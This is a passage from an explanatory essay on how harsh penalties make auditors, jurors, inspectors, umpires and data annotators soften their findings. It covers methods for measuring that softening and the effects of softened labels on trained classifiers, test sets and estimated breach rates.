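Auditors can also correct a company's softened ratings of its own control problems. In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, Bedard and Graham (2011) examined audit firm records and found that clients often rated problems as less severe than the auditors did. The company bears the penalty directly, so it has more reason to prefer the lower rating. It may also understand the accounting rules less well than its auditor. The findings are consistent with softening, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the penalty, dependence or honest mistakes.

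### Warnings that might cause a failure

An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year must say so in the audit report. This "going-concern" warning can frighten lenders and suppliers, and so cause the failure it predicts. That gives the auditor a reason to withhold the warning even when the evidence is strong, because the company might survive without it.

Auditors seem to consider the consequences of a qualified opinion when deciding whether to give one. In an experiment that Thomas Kida published in 1980, audit partners' willingness to qualify their opinion depended both on whether they recognised that a company was in trouble and on the consequences they expected, such as hastening the company's failure or losing the client. The experiment measured what partners said they would do, and it is hard to separate their concern for the company from their concern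 for the fee.

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (2013), a research review by Carson and colleagues, reports that roughly half of the American companies that went bankrupt had received no going-concern warning in their previous audit. But most companies that did receive one survived the following year. The missed bankruptcies alone do not prove that auditors were too lenient, because some failures are sudden and a lower threshold would have meant warning even more companies that survived.

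DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no association between the fees an auditor earned for other services and its willingness to issue a warning. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the value of keeping a client happy.

The auditor's own risk also seems to affect the threshold. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005) compared bankruptcies before and after December 2001, when the collapse of the energy company Enron put auditors under intense scrutiny. Companies that went bankrupt afterwards were more likely to have received a warning. A warning was presumably as dangerous to a company as before, but missing a failure had become riskier for the auditor, which raises C_FN and lowers the threshold. The economy and the mix of failing companies also changed, so the scandal may not account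 for the whole increase. Fear of causing a failure plausibly explains some missing warnings, but these studies do not show how many.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Auditors can also badly soften their findings when the companies they audit choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. An auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the plant's business.

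*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

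Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% exceeded it in repeat measurements. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. These plants also reduced their pollution, probably because the regulator had truthful reports to act on.

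The legal limits and the penalties for exceeding them were the same for both groups, so the severity of the penalty cannot explain the difference between the groups. A lack of skill or equipment cannot explain it either, since auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. Unclear rules are also an unlikely explanation, because a plant's emissions are either above the limit or below it, whereas an inspector must judge whether a resident's dehydration is harmful.

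The penalty still mattered indirectly, because without it the plants would have had less reason to want a false report. But the auditors needed to please the plants as customers, which gave them a reason to file false reports even if they did not feel sorry for the plants or think the rules too harsh. Most of the false reports disappeared when the plants could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment does not show which change had the largest effect. A scheme that copied only the central fund, without the repeat measurements, might improve reporting much less.

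## How to measure the softening

Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat can show that a finding was too mild, but not why. To establish that the penalty caused the leniency, researchers also have to vary the penalty and check whether the findings change.

### The basic procedure

Suppose a company suspects that its inspectors overlook falsified safety logs because falsification leads to dismissal. It could test this in four steps:

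1. Fix the cases. Choose a set of logs and give every inspector the same evidence about each one. Include doubtful logs, where a higher threshold would change the finding, and some clear falsifications, to catch inspectors who excuse what they are sure of.
2. Obtain a reference judgement of each log. Door records might show whether the employee was in the building, or specialists who do not know the penalty could judge the file.
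3. Vary only the stated penalty. Tell some inspectors that a recorded falsification leads to a written warning, and others that it leads to dismissal. Keep the instructions, time limit and pay the same.
4. Compare the share of logs that inspectors recorded as falsified under each penalty, and then compare both sets of findings with the reference judgements.

If both groups judge the same logs, the company can detect softening without step 2, but it needs the reference judgements to learn which findings disappeared. This matters because the company might be pleased if dismissal only made inspectors drop false accusations.

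### Randomised penalty statements

If the statements are assigned to inspectors at random, the groups will differ in experience, politics and general leniency only by chance. Each inspector should normally see just one statement, because if the penalty changed from log to log, the inspectors would notice and might work out what the company was testing.

The design fails if inspectors don't believe the statement or, as Kaplan and Krupa's experiment suggests, if they think nobody will act on their findings. A company can't honestly say that an invented case will get someone fired, but it can use real files and draw lots to decide which ones can lead only to a warning. The penalties are then real, and if the company draws lots after employees have filled in their logs, employees can't change their behaviour in response.

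Raters who are not told the penalty may assume a severe one. In Teitcher's second experiment, mock jurors in the manslaughter case expected the judge to impose 3.8 years after reading about a term of 2 to 6 years, and 13.6 years after reading about a term of 7 to 20. Those who read nothing about the penalty expected 11.7 years, close to what the severe-penalty group expected. It is safer to compare two stated penalties and ask the raters afterwards which penalty they expected.

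### The same cases under both penalties

A company can also have each log judged under both statements, which removes differences between logs from the comparison. Here are invented results for 300 logs:

| | Recorded under dismissal | Not recorded under dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded under warning** | 78 | 42 |
| **Not recorded under warning** | 18 | 162 |

Inspectors recorded 120 falsifications (40%) under the warning and 96 (32%) under dismissal. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the 60 logs whose finding changed. If the penalty made no difference, about 30 should have changed in each direction. The test statistic is

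(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 9.6,

and chance alone would produce a value that high about twice in 1,000 studies. The 18 logs that inspectors recorded only under dismissal are a useful reminder that people often disagree with each other, or with themselves, for no particular reason.

An inspector who sees a log twice may remember the first answer and repeat it, which would hide softening. The company can avoid this by giving each log to two inspectors and randomly choosing who works under which penalty. If the same person must judge a log twice, several weeks should pass between the judgments, and half the inspectors should work under the threat of dismissal first, in case people become stricter or more careless with practice.

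### Blind re-rating of past cases

A cheaper test uses old files. New inspectors rate them without seeing the original finding or the penalty, and the company compares their ratings with the original ones at each penalty level. Suppose the original inspectors recorded a breach in 10% of cases that could lead to dismissal, and the new ones record it in 18%. In cases that could lead only to a warning, the figures are 20% and 22%. If the 2-point gap for warnings reflects leniency that applies whatever the penalty, the other 6 points of the 8-point gap for dismissals are the estimate of softening.

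This assumes that general leniency is the same in both categories and that the files contain everything the first inspectors saw. An inspector who wants to spare someone may leave damaging details out of the notes, and a new inspector would then honestly agree with the softened finding. Federal nursing home inspectors avoided that problem by visiting the homes themselves.

A fair sample for re-rating includes both "breach" and "no breach" files. Re-rating only the "no breach" files, a common mistake, can reveal missed breaches but not false positives. Missed breaches alone don't show softening, because even a rater who weighed both errors equally in the earlier worked example left 76 real breaches among 840 "no breach" findings.

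### Before and after a change

When a company changes a penalty, it can compare findings from before and after the change, preferably alongside a category whose penalty stayed the same, as Bindler and Hjalmarsson did for the Old Bailey. Such comparisons often mislead because companies rarely change only the penalty. They may introduce new training or a new form in the same month, and employees who hear about the penalty may behave better.

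Researchers can slip the same few dozen old files into the inspectors' queue before and after the penalty change. If the findings on those files also become milder, the reason cannot be better behaviour, though it could still be new training.

### A pile-up below the limit

When the penalty depends on whether a number crosses a limit, softened findings should collect just below that limit, like the Old Bailey's thirty-nine shillings or the Gujarat pollution readings. An analyst can estimate how many there are by grouping the readings into narrow bands and drawing a smooth curve through the bands well away from the limit. Suppose there is a fine for readings above 103 units, and the curve predicts 50 readings in the band just below the limit and 45 in the band just above. If the actual counts are 80 and 15, about 30 readings seem to have moved from above the limit to below it.

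Looking for a pile-up of readings just under the limit requires neither an experiment nor a reference judgement. However, a plant that adjusts its filters to stay just under the limit produces the same pattern. Repeat measurements can show whether the plant or a lenient inspector is responsible. Readings also collect at round numbers, so a pile-up just below a limit of 100 would be weaker evidence of leniency than one just below a limit of 103. The method also misses an inspector who records a reading of 110 as 80, because 80 is too far below the limit to add to the pile-up.

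### A higher threshold or worse judgement

A severe penalty could lower the number of breaches that raters catch by making them stricter about proof, or by making them anxious and less accurate. The reference judgements separate these effects. Let H be the share of real breaches that raters record and F the share of innocent cases that they wrongly record. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the signal detection model,

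d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the cut-off score is −z(F).

The table applies these formulas to 200 breaches and 800 innocent cases. The first two rows use the cost ratios of 1 and 3 from the earlier worked example, and the last is new:

| Situation | Breaches caught | False positives | d′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild penalty | 124 | 36 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Severe penalty, higher threshold | 81 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
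| Severe penalty, worse discrimination | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The number of real breaches that raters record falls by almost the same amount in both severe cases, but the number of false positives differs. A manager who looked only at the total would miss the loss of discrimination, because the raters in the last row record 160 breaches, the same number as under the mild penalty.

### Finding the threshold from stated probabilities

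These formulas cannot show whether a rater demands more proof or has come to see the same evidence as weaker. To find out, ask each rater for a finding and for the probability that a breach occurred. Logistic regression, a method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, then relates the two. If P is the chance that a rater records a breach and p is the rater's stated probability, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + βp,

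where α and β are numbers that the regression estimates from the data. The threshold is the value of p at which recording and not recording are equally likely. At that point P is 0.5, the left side is ln(1) = 0, and so

**p = −α / β.**

Suppose β is 10 for all inspectors, but α is −6 for those who expect a warning and −8 for those who expect dismissal. The first group's threshold is then 0.60 and the second's is 0.80. If an inspector thinks a log is 70% likely to be false, the equation gives a 73% chance of a recorded breach when the inspector expects a warning and 27% when the inspector expects dismissal. The slope β measures how consistently inspectors apply their threshold. With α = −4 and β = 5, the threshold would also be 0.80, but the findings would depend less closely on the stated probabilities.

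If the threshold stays at 0.60 but inspectors who expect dismissal give lower probabilities for the same logs, the penalty has changed how they judge the evidence. An estimated threshold above 1 suggests that many inspectors would not record a breach even if they were certain of it, as the earlier formula predicts when C_TP exceeds C_FN.

The method relies on raters giving honest probabilities. Teitcher asked for the verdict first, and someone who has just voted "not guilty" may lower their estimate of the probability of guilt to justify the vote. Researchers could randomize the order of the two questions, although someone who gives a probability first may then feel bound to give a verdict that matches it.

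Teitcher's thesis treats two thresholds as equal if their 95% intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. In the theft case, the threshold was 58.9% when jurors read nothing about the penalty and 80.1% when they read that it was 7 to 20 years. The standard errors were 8.5 and 3.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(8.5² + 3.2²), or about 9.1 points. The difference of 21.2 points is 2.3 times that, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02.

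This could still be chance, since six groups can be paired in 15 ways. The two stated penalties also produced similar thresholds (76% and 80% for theft, 77% and 76% for manslaughter). Mentioning a penalty may have made jurors more cautious about the theft, but there is little sign that the length of the penalty did.

### Models of strict and lenient raters

Organisations that employ many raters often use *many-facet Rasch models* to estimate how strict each one is. For a yes-or-no finding, a simple version is

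ln(P / (1 − P)) = S − L,

where S is how serious the case looks and L is the rater's leniency. More elaborate versions add terms for severity grades or types of case. If raters judge overlapping sets of cases, the model can separate a lenient rater from one who happened to receive mild cases.

The model cannot detect softening that all the raters share. Suppose a case has seriousness S = 1 and three raters have leniencies of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their chances of recording a breach are 82%, 73% and 62%. If a harsher penalty raises everyone's leniency by 1, the chances fall to 62%, 50% and 38%. The model needs a zero point, and analysts usually set the average leniency to 0. The estimated leniencies would therefore stay the same, and the estimate of S would fall to 0, as if the case had become less serious.

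To fix this, the company can hold S constant for some cases by using reference judgements, or have raters judge the same cases under both penalties and add a term for the penalty. With enough judgements per rater, it can also estimate who softens most.

### What baseball umpires show

Few raters have their judgements checked as thoroughly as baseball umpires. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls a *strike* if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate at roughly the height of the batter's torso and thighs, and a *ball* if it did not. The batter is out after three strikes and goes to first base after four balls. Cameras have tracked pitches in every major-league stadium since 2008, so researchers can test whether umpires need stronger evidence for a call that ends the batter's turn.

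A strikeout is the normal result of a third strike, and few people would think it too harsh. These studies therefore test how people make decisive calls and provide little evidence about disproportionate penalties.

Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed just over a million calls by baseball umpires from 2009 to 2011. When the batter already had two strikes, umpires called strikes on only 31% of the borderline pitches they would normally call strikes half the time. The average umpire acted as if he had to be 64% sure before calling a third strike, and even the least affected umpire acted as if he had to be 55% sure. Under the threshold rule, an umpire who must be 64% sure treats wrongly calling a third strike as about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly calling a ball (0.64 / 0.36).

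Green and Daniels thought the effect was instinctive because it was stronger when umpires had to decide immediately. Green said in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Do We Shy Away From Pivotal Calls?* that for some borderline pitches, the most biased umpires went from calling a strike about half the time to calling a ball almost every time.

In an article for Baseball Prospectus, Guy Molyneux offers a different explanation. With two strikes, batters swing at anything close and pitchers usually throw outside the zone, so a pitch that the batter leaves alone is probably a ball. An umpire who only wants to be right should lean towards "ball" whenever he is unsure. The table gives Molyneux's figures for 2010 to 2015, with d′ and the cut-off calculated from them:

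| Balls–strikes | Called pitches truly in the zone | True strikes called strikes | True balls called strikes | d′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 44% | 87% | 15% | 2.2 | 1.04 |
| 0–1 | 23% | 74% | 7% | 2.1 | 1.48 |
| 0–2 | 9% | 63% | 3% | 2.2 | 1.88 |

Discrimination barely changes, while the cut-off rises with each strike. The theory that umpires avoid decisive calls does not easily explain the rise of 0.44 after the first strike, because another strike would not end the batter's turn. Under the signal detection model, umpires who cared only about accuracy would respond to the change in the pitches by raising the cut-off 0.44 after one strike and 0.94 after two. The actual shifts are 0.44 and 0.84. The calculation is rough because pitches do not follow bell curves exactly, but it suggests that reluctance explains little of the shift. Someone who ignored the change in the pitches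 would wrongly conclude that umpires at 0–2 treat a wrong strike as about six times worse, relative to a wrong ball, than they do at 0–0.

Green and Daniels acknowledged in 2014 that beliefs could replace costs in their model, and later adopted a similar explanation. A 2017 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires*, quotes their conclusion that umpires combine prior expectations with what they see in a way that "approximates Bayes rule". Green told Knowledge at Wharton that a batter's decision not to swing is a clue, because the batter may have seen something the umpire missed.

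A Boston University article seems to contradict this. It claims that umpires are much more likely to call a true ball a strike when there are two strikes. The two claims may use different denominators. In Molyneux's figures, umpires wrongly call strikes on 15% of true balls at 0–0 and 3% at 0–2. But true strikes are so rare at 0–2 that about 32% of the strikes called there are wrong, compared with 18% at 0–0. Anyone who reports an error rate for a labelling scheme should say what it is a percentage of.

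High stakes can also make people better at telling cases apart. According to an article from the University of Maryland, Archsmith and colleagues found that umpires were much more accurate when a call mattered more to the result of the game. A severe penalty could likewise make raters more careful, and a study that measured only overall accuracy might then miss some of the softening.

People can get better at telling cases apart and still be biased. Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, examined three million calls from 2008 to 2015, when the league introduced incentives for accuracy. Umpires became about a third more consistent at the edges of the strike zone, but the zone stayed about 0.2 inches wider for the home team's pitchers. They infer that the bias affects the decision and not what umpires see. Kapons and Kelly, whose evidence includes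 umpires' calls, suggest instead that expectations shape how people interpret information in the first place.

### When machines check the umpires

In 2024 South Korea's top baseball league gave every ball-strike call to an automated system. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, compared pitches at the same locations before and after the change. Near the edges of the zone, human umpires had been 6.7 percentage points less likely to call a strike when the batter had two strikes. The automated system showed no detectable difference. This doesn't show whether the umpires were reluctant to call a third strike or were guessing sensibly, because automation would remove either effect.

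The study also shows why earlier trends matter. On the outside edge of the zone, called strikes fell by 7.0 points compared with the two previous seasons, but by only 3.2 points compared with the more recent of the two alone, because umpires had already begun to call fewer strikes there before the machine arrived.

Major League Baseball kept its umpires, but in 2026 it let players appeal a limited number of calls to an automated system. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026. Before the analysis, they restored the umpire's original decision wherever an appeal had reversed it. A company should likewise keep each rater's first answer, because the result after appeal does not show what the rater decided.

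The official strike zone changed when appeals began, so Lee and colleagues measured every season against one fixed zone. They also compared 2026 with the trend over the previous eleven seasons instead of with 2025 alone. The zone that umpires called moved closer to the automated zone than the trend predicted, while their consistency largely followed its existing trend. Umpires therefore seem to have moved their threshold without a matching jump in their ability to tell balls from strikes. But every umpire became subject to appeals at once, so there is no comparison group to show that appeals caused the shift.

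Even a camera's calls depend on how the rule is defined. *Inside Baseball* (2026) distinguishes the rulebook's strike zone, a three-dimensional space that depends on the batter's stance, from the American automated zone, a flat rectangle between 27% and 53.5% of the batter's height. The same pitch can be a strike under one and a ball under the other. If specialists provide a company's reference judgements, they and the inspectors must use the same definition of a breach.

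### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose a company wants to detect a fall in recorded breaches from 40% to 32%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of judgements in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

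The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Putting in the rates gives

n = 7.84 × (0.240 + 0.218) / 0.0064 ≈ 560.

The company therefore needs about 560 judgements under each penalty, or 1,120 in total. Detecting a fall half as large, from 40% to 36%, would take about 2,300 under each penalty.

These figures are correct only if judgements are independent, but an inspector who is lenient about one log tends to be lenient about others. If each inspector judges m logs and judgements by the same inspector have a correlation of r, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 logs per inspector and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 1,100 judgements from 55 inspectors. Having five inspectors judge hundreds of logs each would be a poor substitute, because the result would depend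 heavily on which five were chosen.

Judging the same logs under both penalties can reduce the work considerably. If the judgment becomes more lenient for 14% of logs and harsher for 6%, as in the McNemar example, judging about 240 logs twice gives 80% power. This again assumes that the pairs are independent.

### Signs that the effect is not real

A change in the mix of cases can look like softening. In the worked example with equal error costs, raters record 160 breaches when 200 of the 1,000 cases are real breaches. If real breaches fall to 100 and the raters keep the same cut-off, they record about 103. If they notice that breaches are rarer and adjust as Molyneux's umpires do, they record about 62.

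Comparing the findings with reference judgements does not fully solve this problem. The raters who adjust catch 46% of real breaches instead of 62%, so they appear to have softened although they still weigh the two errors equally. A company should suspect this adjustment if the reference judgements show that breaches became rarer as the findings became milder. Giving both groups the same mix of cases, and telling them it is the same, rules out this explanation.

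The people being judged may also change their behaviour. In Cho and Lee's data, the share of pitches thrown high rose from 30.2% in the last season with human umpires to 34.6% in the first with the automated system, which called more strikes at the top of the zone. Right-handed pitchers had already been throwing higher, and left-handers caught up within a season. Yet the overall share of called strikes hardly changed, from 32.3% to 32.4%. The total can stay stable even when both the judgements and the behaviour being judged change a lot. In a company, employees who fear dismissal may also hide falsification better, so inspectors would find less of it without having become more lenient.

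Finally, raters may guess the purpose of the test. Some will soften their findings because they think the researcher expects it, while others will be stricter than usual to prove that the penalty doesn't sway them. An effect may come from such guessing if it appears only after raters have seen both penalties, or only among people who can say afterwards what the study was about. Researchers can also give another group an equally long statement about something irrelevant, such as how many years the company keeps the file. If that group's findings are also milder than those of people who read no extra statement, the extra text may be responsible instead of the penalty.

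## What softened labels do to a trained model, and how to correct them

Companies often train models on old findings. A content platform may use its moderators' decisions to build a filter, and the company with the falsified safety logs could use its inspectors' files to screen new ones. Training adjusts a model's answers to match the recorded labels. If a penalty has softened those labels, the model learns the more lenient standard and applies it to later cases, including those where nobody faces a penalty.

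### Judging the features or judging the rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people label the same thing differently when a rule is involved. They invented four codes:

- A dress code banned high skin exposure, clothes with text or pictures, and short shorts or skirts.
- A school meal policy ruled out meals with a lot of sugar or fried food, or without a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
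- An apartment building refused dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- A discussion forum removed comments that were obscene, threatening or negative about characteristics such as race or religion.

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item under each condition. One group gave *factual labels*. They said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone reported at least one feature. Another group gave *violation labels*. They read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

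People reported fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they judged the features, although the two methods should agree because the features define the violation. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disputed.

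Part of the gap could arise because someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes, but the violation group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. In a smaller check, asking about the features first made no significant difference, which suggests that people weren't leaving boxes unticked to match a verdict they had already given. The gap also remained when a third group learned the purpose of the labels (for instance, whether clothes suited an office or school) without seeing the rule.

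The study has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited people for each condition in successive batches on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, instead of assigning them at random. They also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of cases, most of which are clear.

The researchers then trained standard image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with violation labels. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss in accuracy was equivalent to adding 20 to 40% random label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For forum comments, switching to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model. The comment results varied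 a lot between training runs, so that comparison is less reliable than the others.

### No penalty in the experiment

Balagopalan and colleagues did not state or vary a penalty. The forum code came closest to stating one, because it required that offending comments not stay up. The experiment therefore shows that people are milder when they apply a rule, but it did not test whether a harsher penalty makes them milder still.

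The researchers suggest that people give more weight to false positives when judging violations because wrongly finding a violation may harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. This corresponds to a higher C_FP in the threshold rule. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) interprets the result similarly, as a sign that annotators consider who might be penalised.

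This guess is reasonable, but the sizes of the gaps don't fit it very well. Wrongly declaring a plate of chips unfit for a school canteen harms hardly anyone, yet meals had one of the two largest gaps. The gaps were smallest for clothing and comments, where a particular person would take the blame. The vagueness of the features may matter more. "High sugar content" is hard to judge from a photograph, and people may hesitate to call something a violation when they can't say where the limit is.

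### Which label a model should learn

Balagopalan and colleagues regard the violation label as the right target, because such a model is meant to reproduce how people would judge whether a rule was broken. A model trained on factual labels would be harsher than the people it replaced, and anyone it judged could fairly complain. They concede it is an open question whether good judgement starts from the facts or from the verdict.

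Annotators can be lenient for a bad reason. The purpose of a school's dress code may properly affect which skirts count as short, and a model should learn that. But if annotators excuse a skirt because the school expels pupils for violations, a model trained on their labels will also excuse it when the school only wants to count violations or send a reminder. The label doesn't show which reason the annotators had.

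Comparing factual labels with violation labels doesn't show how much of the difference is due to softening. If a company finds a gap of 15 points between the two, some of it may reflect a sensible reading of the rule. To measure the softening, the company has to collect violation labels under two different penalties and see how much they change. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend training on judgements from "idealized settings that manage or mitigate bias", and a setting in which no penalty depends on the answer would be a natural candidate.

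### Annotators who know what their labels will do

In several experiments, researchers have told people that their answers would train an AI. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Of the 213 people whose choices they analysed, 110 knew that an AI would learn from those choices and that they would meet it in a later session. These participants rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did, but treated fairer offers the same way.

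They were being stricter, and it cost them little. Each person's bonus was 5% of the payout from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 put 15 cents at risk. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only strangers would meet the AI. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) found that people who knew how their training data would affect later people behaved more generously only if the algorithm might also harm the participants themselves.

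Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies in which people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after learning that the training was over. If softening persists in the same way, which nobody has tested, inspectors who have worked for years under the threat of dismissal may stay lenient for a while after the company withdraws the threat.

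It is also unclear whether the participants were thinking about consequences. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers did not ask about motives, and that Kool thought people might have been "taking the easy way out". Three later experiments support his explanation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool set up the game so that accepting unfair offers would earn people more money immediately and later, but those training the AI still rejected them. The researchers infer that the rejections were intuitive.

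Small changes in framing can also alter labels. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators prompted to draw on their lived experience gave higher harm ratings than a control group (3.12 against 2.78 on average). The groups had only 60 and 44 people, so the difference could be partly chance.

None of these experiments varied a penalty, but they show that annotators respond to what they know about a task, sometimes by becoming stricter. The main reason to expect annotators to soften their labels is still evidence from jurors, managers and inspectors. Keeping annotators ignorant of a label's purpose also has a drawback. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey in which over two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers thought knowing the purpose would help them with confusing tasks.

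### Why softened labels are not random noise

People who train models often tolerate a fair number of wrong labels, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. To see why, suppose that raters flip 16% of all labels by accident, whether the true answer is "breach" or "no breach". If 70% of the cases that look a certain way are real breaches, the share that raters record as breaches is

0.84 × 0.70 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.64.

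This is below 70% but still above one half. If 30% are real breaches, the recorded share is 36%, still below one half. So, given enough examples, a model that flags a case when a breach is more likely than not will flag the same cases as it would have with perfect labels.

Softened labels in the running example contain about the same number of mistakes (162 in 1,000), but 160 of them are missed breaches and only 2 are false positives. The table compares the labels under the two cost ratios used earlier:

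| | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "Breach" labels | 160 | 42 |
| Share of them that are correct | 77% | 96% |
| "No breach" labels | 840 | 958 |
| Share of them that are wrong | 9% | 17% |

The more cautious raters' mistakes are mostly breaches they labeled "no breach". Few people check the "no breach" labels, which far outnumber the recorded breaches. A manager who reviews only a few dozen recorded breaches will find almost nothing wrong and may conclude that the labels have improved.

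What a model learns from these labels depends on how the raters softened them. If they raised their threshold and the model sees the same evidence they saw, it will learn the raised threshold and flag only cases with a score above 2.84. The result is worse if they excused 80% of real breaches out of pity, however strong the evidence. Raters then record a breach only 20% of the time, even in the kinds of case that are always breaches, so a model that gives the more likely label will call every case "no breach".

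Collecting more labels does not help in either situation, because averaging cannot remove a shift that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this argument to preference data, in which raters choose the better of two AI answers and developers train a model to favour the kind of answer raters chose. The paper concerns shifts caused by stress instead of penalties, and it offers a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

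### A test set with the same fault

Developers normally set aside part of their labelled data to test the finished model. If the same raters labelled that part under the same penalty, the test measures how well the model has copied their softened labels.

Suppose a company trains two models on the evidence from the running example. The first has learned the softened cut-off of 2.84, and the second uses 1.69, the best cut-off when both errors are equally costly. The company tests both on 1,000 new cases:

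| | Agreement with softened test labels | Agreement with the truth | Real breaches caught, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 2.84 | 100% | 84% | 40 |
| Cut-off 1.69 | 88% | 89% | 124 |

The company would choose the first model, which looks perfect but misses four out of five breaches. The second model flags 118 cases that are innocent according to the softened labels. All 118 count as false positives in the test, although 84 are real breaches.

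A majority vote among such raters has the same fault, yet Fleisig and colleagues point out that even researchers who study annotator disagreement mostly still test their models against majority votes. The test cases need reference judgements instead. A few hundred are enough to reveal a fault of this size, and the company can leave the much larger training set unchanged until it knows whether there is a problem.

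### Recovering the true breach rate

The reference judgements also make it possible to correct the count of breaches. The method dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who wanted to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Sensitivity* is the share of real breaches that raters record, and *specificity* is the share of innocent cases that they correctly leave alone. Both come from the reference sample:

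1. Draw a random sample from all the cases, including those with a "no breach" finding, and obtain a reference judgement of each.
2. Among the real breaches in the sample, calculate the share that the raters recorded. This is the sensitivity. In the severe version of the running example it is 40 / 200, or 0.20.
3. Among the innocent cases, calculate the share that the raters did not record. This is the specificity, here 798 / 800, or 0.9975.
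4. Take the recorded breach rate for the whole set, q, which is 0.042.

If the true rate is π, raters record a share π × sensitivity correctly and a share (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. The two add up to q. Solving for π gives

**π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).**

In the example, this gives (0.042 + 0.9975 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.9975 − 1) = 0.0395 / 0.1975 = 20%, the true rate.

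The answer is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate for AI models that grade answers, but the formula works for any rater:

Var(π) = [q(1 − q) / n + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec) / m₀ + π² × sens(1 − sens) / m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

Here n is the number of cases with ordinary findings, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of innocent cases and real breaches in the reference sample. With 1,000 ordinary findings and 500 reference judgements (400 innocent cases and 100 breaches), the 95% interval around 20% extends about 10 points either way, compared with about 6 points for the milder raters (sensitivity 0.62, specificity 0.955). Softening widens the interval because it shrinks the denominator from 0.575 to 0.1975. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)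 also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

These intervals assume that the findings are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for related judgements by repeatedly resampling whole scientific papers instead of single comparisons. A company could similarly resample inspectors, keeping each inspector's findings together.

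It would have been simpler and better here to count the breaches directly in the 500 randomly chosen cases with reference judgements. The sample contains 100 breaches, which gives an estimate of 20%, plus or minus 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction can do better than this direct count. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even with unlimited ordinary findings, and badly softened findings fall far below that.

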